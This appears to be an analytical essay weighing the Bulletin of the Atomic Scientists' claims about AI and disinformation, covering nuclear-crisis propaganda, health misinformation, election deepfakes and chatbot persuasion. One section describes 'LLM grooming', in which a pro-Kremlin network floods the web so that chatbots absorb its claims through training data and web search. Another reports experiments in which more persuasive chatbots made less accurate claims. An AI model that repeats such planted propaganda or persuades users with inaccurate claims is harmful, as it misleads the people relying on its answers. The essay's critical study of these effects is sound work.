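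RIA Novosti, a state news agency, first published the claim on its website on a Sunday morning and attributed it to "credible sources in various countries," according to Antelava in *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*. Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defense minister, made the same accusation in calls to NATO defense ministers, as PBS's *Ukraine warns Russia may be plotting dirty bomb attack* recounts. On Monday, his ministry announced that Russian forces were preparing to operate amid radioactive contamination, Hennigan (2022) reported for Time.

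Hardly any of this required AI. Drollette writes that Putin used deepfakes, but reporters at the time described a news article with anonymous sources, some phone calls and a ministry announcement, all of which a government could have managed in 1962. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the following month. The episode is good evidence that governments use disinformation in nuclear crises, but it does little to support the premise that AI makes the problem worse.

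Russia's "dirty bomb" claim doesn't fit Lin's account of deceived analysts very well either. The United States, France and Britain rejected it in a joint statement that same Sunday, according to AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022). "No one believed the assertions," wrote Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. But the claim had an effect. Officials who recognized the lie had to ask why Russia was telling it. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told PBS that the claim was meant to create fear and uncertainty and had partly succeeded, "because people worry."

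It is uncertain how close the world came to nuclear war. Bill Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a "genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in that period, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*. As Ukraine advanced, US intelligence raised its estimate of the odds from 5% to 10%, and then to 50% if Ukraine surrounded and destroyed the Russian army at Kherson, according to a newsletter article, *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*. CSIS's *Six Days in October* places the allegation after two months of Russian setbacks. The disinformation therefore looks more like a symptom of the danger than its main cause, though a successful pretext might have made a strike easier for Putin to justify.

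It is also hard to know what prevented escalation. The quick joint rejection weakened the pretext. The direct channels Shoigu used to spread the falsehood also let Western ministers answer him. In November the Russian army withdrew across the river, so the encirclement that American officials feared never happened. Russia has since made a similar accusation. In February 2026 one of its intelligence services said France and Britain were considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, and officials in all three countries quickly denied it, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026).

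### Health, climate and the slow route

*How to counter health misinformation when it's coming from the top*, by Lisa Fazio, is the Bulletin issue's fullest treatment of how false information can make dangers more likely over time. In passages reposted by Stephens (2026), Fazio defines health misinformation as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time." A true statement can therefore be misinformation if it implies such a claim. In 2021, for example, a widely shared Chicago Tribune headline said that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The doctor had died, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was a plausible cause.

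Fazio admits that it is difficult to measure how misinformation changes people's health decisions. She borrows a comparison from Claire Wardle, another misinformation researcher, who likens it to water dripping on a rock. One drop does nothing visible, but many drops change the rock's shape over time. A study of one false post might therefore find no effect. The claim that the effects build up is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can always respond to a finding of no effect by saying that people need more exposure.

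Fazio and her colleagues identified four points at which people could interrupt misinformation. In the case of vaccines, that might mean:

- **Supply:** medical boards discipline doctors who promote false cures, so fewer false claims appear.
- **Demand:** health agencies answer the questions that worried parents are asking before someone else does.
- **Distribution:** platforms stop recommending false posts.
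- **Uptake:** doctors and teachers help people recognize misleading claims, so fewer people believe the ones they see.

AI's clearest effect is to increase the supply of false claims by making them cheaper to produce. Whether it also leads more people to believe them depends on how persuasive AI-written material is.

The scheme is much harder to apply when the government is the source, and Fazio writes that the biggest spreaders of health misinformation now control public health in the United States. A medical board can't discipline a cabinet secretary for a policy. News outlets have to report what the health department announces, which ensures its distribution. Parents who want reliable answers may go straight to an official website. The government can also appoint the experts who decide what counts as "accepted scientific evidence." Uptake may be the most practical point left to intervene,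 because people can still talk to their own doctors.

The Bulletin has covered at least one case in which AI played a part in false information about climate change. In March 2026, its climate editor, Jessica McKenzie, wrote about a paper that claimed to have found "fatal flaws" in historical data on ocean warming. A clarinetist, a high school student and four climate deniers had written it with help from AI. A career climate scientist called it "absolute nonsense," but it gained attention online. AI can evidently help people without relevant training produce something that looks like research, though it is harder to show that such a paper delays climate policy.

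Interests may explain inaction on climate better than false beliefs do. McKenzie's other article that month describes how the Trump administration tried to stop five wind projects by calling them a threat to national security, although they had already passed Defense Department reviews. Judges were not persuaded. Officials apparently opposed wind power already and needed a reason to give in court, so it seems unlikely that they turned against it because someone had misled them about security.

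The Bulletin's best reply is that politicians and companies that benefit from delay have a motive to spread false claims that make delay acceptable to voters, and that this could tip a close vote. AI would then matter most to groups that, unlike an administration or an oil company, could not previously afford to produce such claims.

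## What has the Bulletin said about deepfakes, propaganda and elections, and does the evidence bear it out?

The Bulletin's contributors agree that false information online does harm, but they disagree about what AI adds. Some worry about realistic fakes. Others think crude ones work at least as well, and two of them worry about propaganda written for chatbots to read. Researchers who looked for AI fakes in the 2024 elections found far fewer than many experts had expected, and no conclusive evidence that fakes had changed a major result. But experiments suggest that chatbots can shift political opinions in conversation, which is a different danger from a viral deepfake.

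### Realistic fakes or popular ones?

In March 2026 Drollette treated realism and volume as the new elements in an old practice. Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021), three researchers with ties to the University of Notre Dame, had told the Bulletin's readers in *Meme Warfare* to worry less about realism. They pointed out that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 US presidential election, despite alarming headlines, and had yet to shape any major world event. Cruder tricks could work far better, they argued, citing a viral video in which a crease in Joe Biden's shirt looked like a wire he was wearing on the debate stage.

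Yankoski and his two colleagues wanted technical defenses to focus on fakes that become popular, however badly made. They wrote that platforms were building AI systems that removed harmful posts mainly by analyzing text, although much of what people post is photos, video, audio and memes. They admitted that systems able to handle all of these would be hard to build. In another Bulletin article, they described an early warning system for manipulated content that might lead to violence, according to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Michael Yankoski* page. Such software could flag an altered photo that was spreading fast, but it would have had more trouble with Biden's shirt, because the video was genuine and only the claim about it was false.

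In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whom a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) introduced as security experts, called the comparison with nuclear war misleadingly simple. They thought AI was more like nuclear winter, the uncertain and spreading disruption that could follow such a war. AI-powered disinformation was already sowing distrust, they wrote, and mass-produced synthetic media were undermining people's shared sense of reality. They mainly wanted policymakers to change their outlook, preparing for disruption across many systems instead of thinking in terms of all or nothing.

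This gradual harm has little in common with Lin's scenarios, in which fakes help push a crisis toward nuclear war. It is also harder to test, because there is no model of how much distrust a given number of fakes would create, like those climate scientists can use to estimate how much sunlight a given amount of soot would block.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, Annie Newport and Nina Jankowicz described a newer method, which has become known as "LLM grooming" after the large language models it targets. Jankowicz once led the Disinformation Governance Board, whose closure the Bulletin regretted in 2023. By 2025 she was running the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that had examined the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The nonprofit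 concluded that the network was probably meant more to manipulate AI systems than to reach human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Russian claims could get into chatbots' answers in two ways. AI developers train their models on enormous numbers of web pages, and chatbots also search the web when people ask about current events. Either way, someone who would never visit a Pravda site could read such a claim in the answer to their own question.

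NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*. Meduza reported that NewsGuard also found leading chatbots repeating the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network was already spreading, so the figure is not the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda. A chatbot may repeat an obscure story because hardly anyone else has written about it, in which case journalists could help by publishing accurate accounts. If the cause is propaganda in the training data, AI companies would have to filter it out.

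The best evidence that the propaganda gets into training data is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. It reports finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and signs that models had absorbed it. These findings don't show how many users then encounter the propaganda or believe it.

The evidence about China is weaker. According to leaked documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), GoLaxy, a company closely aligned with the Chinese government's interests, used AI personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Axios could not verify the documents, and the company denied the claims. Even if the documents are genuine, the profiles are not evidence that anyone persuaded or deceived those politicians.

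### Uscinski's objection

In his March 2026 interview, Joseph Uscinski put more of the responsibility on the people who believe false claims. He said he sympathizes with conspiracy theorists, but "I hold them responsible for their beliefs and behaviors." He recommended telling friends and relatives when they are spreading falsehoods, even though it is awkward.

Drollette writes that conspiracy theories "flourish" in a climate of deepfakes and general distrust. The Fulcrum's *conspiracy theories* reports that in 2022, 59% of Americans thought people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories than 25 years earlier, and most blamed social media and the internet. But the article also cites research by Uscinski that, if correct, means neither social media nor AI has produced a surge of believers.

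The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because believers in conspiracy theories can become more dangerous even if their number stays the same. Uscinski himself notes that leading politicians have accepted such theories, and The Fulcrum reports that the theories now gaining ground are increasingly associated with violence against particular groups. Still, his research gives reason to doubt that the spread of deepfakes means the public is getting more gullible.

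### How many AI fakes did researchers find in 2024?

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI to cause chaos. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reviewed what had happened. They relied on other people's data, including these counts:

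| What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral messages from a sample of 2 million WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| US election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organization Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections | Under 1% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |

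Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Low counts from such different sources are hard to dismiss, but most of them depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognize as AI. They may therefore miss large numbers of ordinary-looking comments written by a language model, which are harder to notice than a fake video.

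The most famous possible exception is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording that suggested the pro-European candidate was planning electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia better explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

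They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. They argue that if AI had swayed many voters, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. This argument works for a landslide, but in a close race a half-point shift could change the winner, and polls would not reveal it because they often miss by two or three points.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars as presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation.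 Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most uses were not deceptive and later corrected this to half, or 39 of 74 if four financial scams are excluded.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Their best-known example is a January 2024 robocall that imitated Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it. The magician who made it with AI said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

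AI saves only a few hundred dollars on one recording, but 1,000 different recordings might cost $300,000 without it and $1,000 with it. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that making more fakes helps little, because AI doesn't make them cheaper to distribute and voters have limited attention. They also argue that people mostly accept misinformation that fits what they already believe, so quality matters less than demand. That would explain why the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes," such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, as AI fakes. It also fits the argument Yankoski and colleagues had made in the Bulletin.

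The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific organization, reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Its researchers counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties were behind 25% of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20%, while 46% had no known source. The researchers recorded 69% as harmful.

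This count does not contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's as much as the percentages suggest. The two teams used different lists, and a chatbot that gives the wrong election date does harm without any intent to deceive. IPIE (2025) took its incidents from media reports, and 69% is the share "portrayed as having a harmful role." Since journalists are more likely to report a malicious deepfake than a helpful translation, the true share could well be lower. IPIE also acknowledged that AI's effect on a given election remains hard to measure. It found an average of about four incidents per country, which is evidence that AI was used in many countries but not that it was used often within each one.

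### Can a persuasive chatbot swing an election?

Campaigns have trouble changing votes even with large budgets. Total spending in the 2024 US election cycle was more than $15 billion. Simon and Altay report that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

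A chatbot may do better than an ad because it can respond to a voter's particular objections. Two large studies from 2025 tested this:

- Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less.
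- Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points.

The British study also casts some doubt on a reassuring suggestion Simon and Altay make in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, that chatbots may persuade people mainly by giving them facts, and so may work best when arguing for what is true. They cite an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program. Hackenburg's team found that models did persuade by making many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those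 claims less accurate. People seem to respond to detailed answers, and can't always tell which details are wrong.

These effects don't translate directly into votes. The researchers paid people to take part, which gave them a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, while a voter at home can simply stop. A few points on a scale of support may not change anyone's vote, and in a real campaign the other side is arguing too. If 5% of a million voters discussed the election with a biased chatbot, and 3% of those changed their vote, 1,500 people would vote differently and the margin would move by at most 3,000 votes. That would rarely matter in a national election, but it could decide a close local one.

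Getting people into the conversation is therefore the hard part. Simon and Altay cite research by Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders when people had to listen, but that campaigns could still reach large audiences more easily by traditional means. This could change if people start asking chatbots about politics without a campaign prompting them. In surveys, the share of people who used generative AI to get news rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find or create information about elections. A company that biased its own chatbot, or a propagandist who influenced one from outside, would not need to buy ads to reach them. This is the best reason to take Newport and Jankowicz's warning seriously, though the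 evidence for it is still thin.

### What the low counts may have missed

*Brave New Ballot*, a report on AI in election campaigns from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, warns against treating the 2024 findings as a reason to be less vigilant. Critics of the skeptics make four main arguments, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Databases built from news reports are bound to miss fakes that circulate in closed groups. They certainly miss some cases, since WIRED's list had 78 and a German Marshall Fund list had 133, though the second covered a longer period. But the best data on private messages support the skeptics' view. The Indian study found AI-generated content in only about 1% of viral WhatsApp messages. It could not rule out heavier use in other countries or in messages that never went viral.

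**Distrust of genuine evidence.** During the 2024 campaign, people claimed that real photographs of a crowd at a Harris event were AI fakes (Atlantic Council, 2024). Some experimental evidence supports a wider effect. In a small German study described by Simon and Altay, people who saw deepfakes trusted all types of media less, even after researchers told them the videos were fake. A much larger analysis, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people were on average good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. That analysis wasn't about AI, but it suggests that the Bulletin's worry about distrust is better founded than its worry about deception.

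**Slow harm.** Repetition can make claims more believable, but not for everyone. In an experiment by Lisa Fazio and other researchers, repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. Fazio's comparison of misinformation to dripping water may therefore hold for people who already trust the source. The eight-month advertising experiment is evidence against a strong cumulative effect, though eight months is short if the damage takes a decade. Daniel Schiff, a researcher quoted by PolitiFact, thinks deepfakes in 2024 were quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, which vote counts would not capture.

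AI technology has clearly improved. In October 2025 NewsGuard tested Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and found that it produced realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez, *OpenAI's Sora*, 2025). It is less clear whether better videos fool more voters. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people predicted a wave of misinformation after new AI models were released in 2019 and 2023, and that it did not come. The persuasion experiments are stronger evidence that better AI matters, because they measured changes in opinion.

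### The 2026 midterms

The skeptics may have overlooked another reason for the low numbers in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, the numbers were low partly because deception was risky, not only because it was unnecessary or hard to distribute. The consultant behind the Biden robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Creators might become bolder if they no longer expected punishment.

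There were signs of this before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In January a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Opponents of the administration also shared AI-generated images that supposedly revealed the faces of masked immigration officers. AI tends to invent facial features, so such images could easily identify the wrong person.

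The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Meta and X labeled some AI-generated content but had replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users. Strategists and experts told the paper that AI campaign ads appeared to be effective. Strategists have an interest in saying so, and the study the paper cited measured how well people recognized deepfakes and how deepfakes affected their opinions, not votes in the midterms.

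The most instructive example may be a video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but Talarico never recorded himself reading them. The committee labeled the video "AI Generated" in tiny letters. Simon and Altay's comparison with political cartoons fits part of this case, since campaigns have always used opponents' words against them. But a viewer who missed the label could easily have mistaken the video for a real recording, which doesn't happen with a cartoon.
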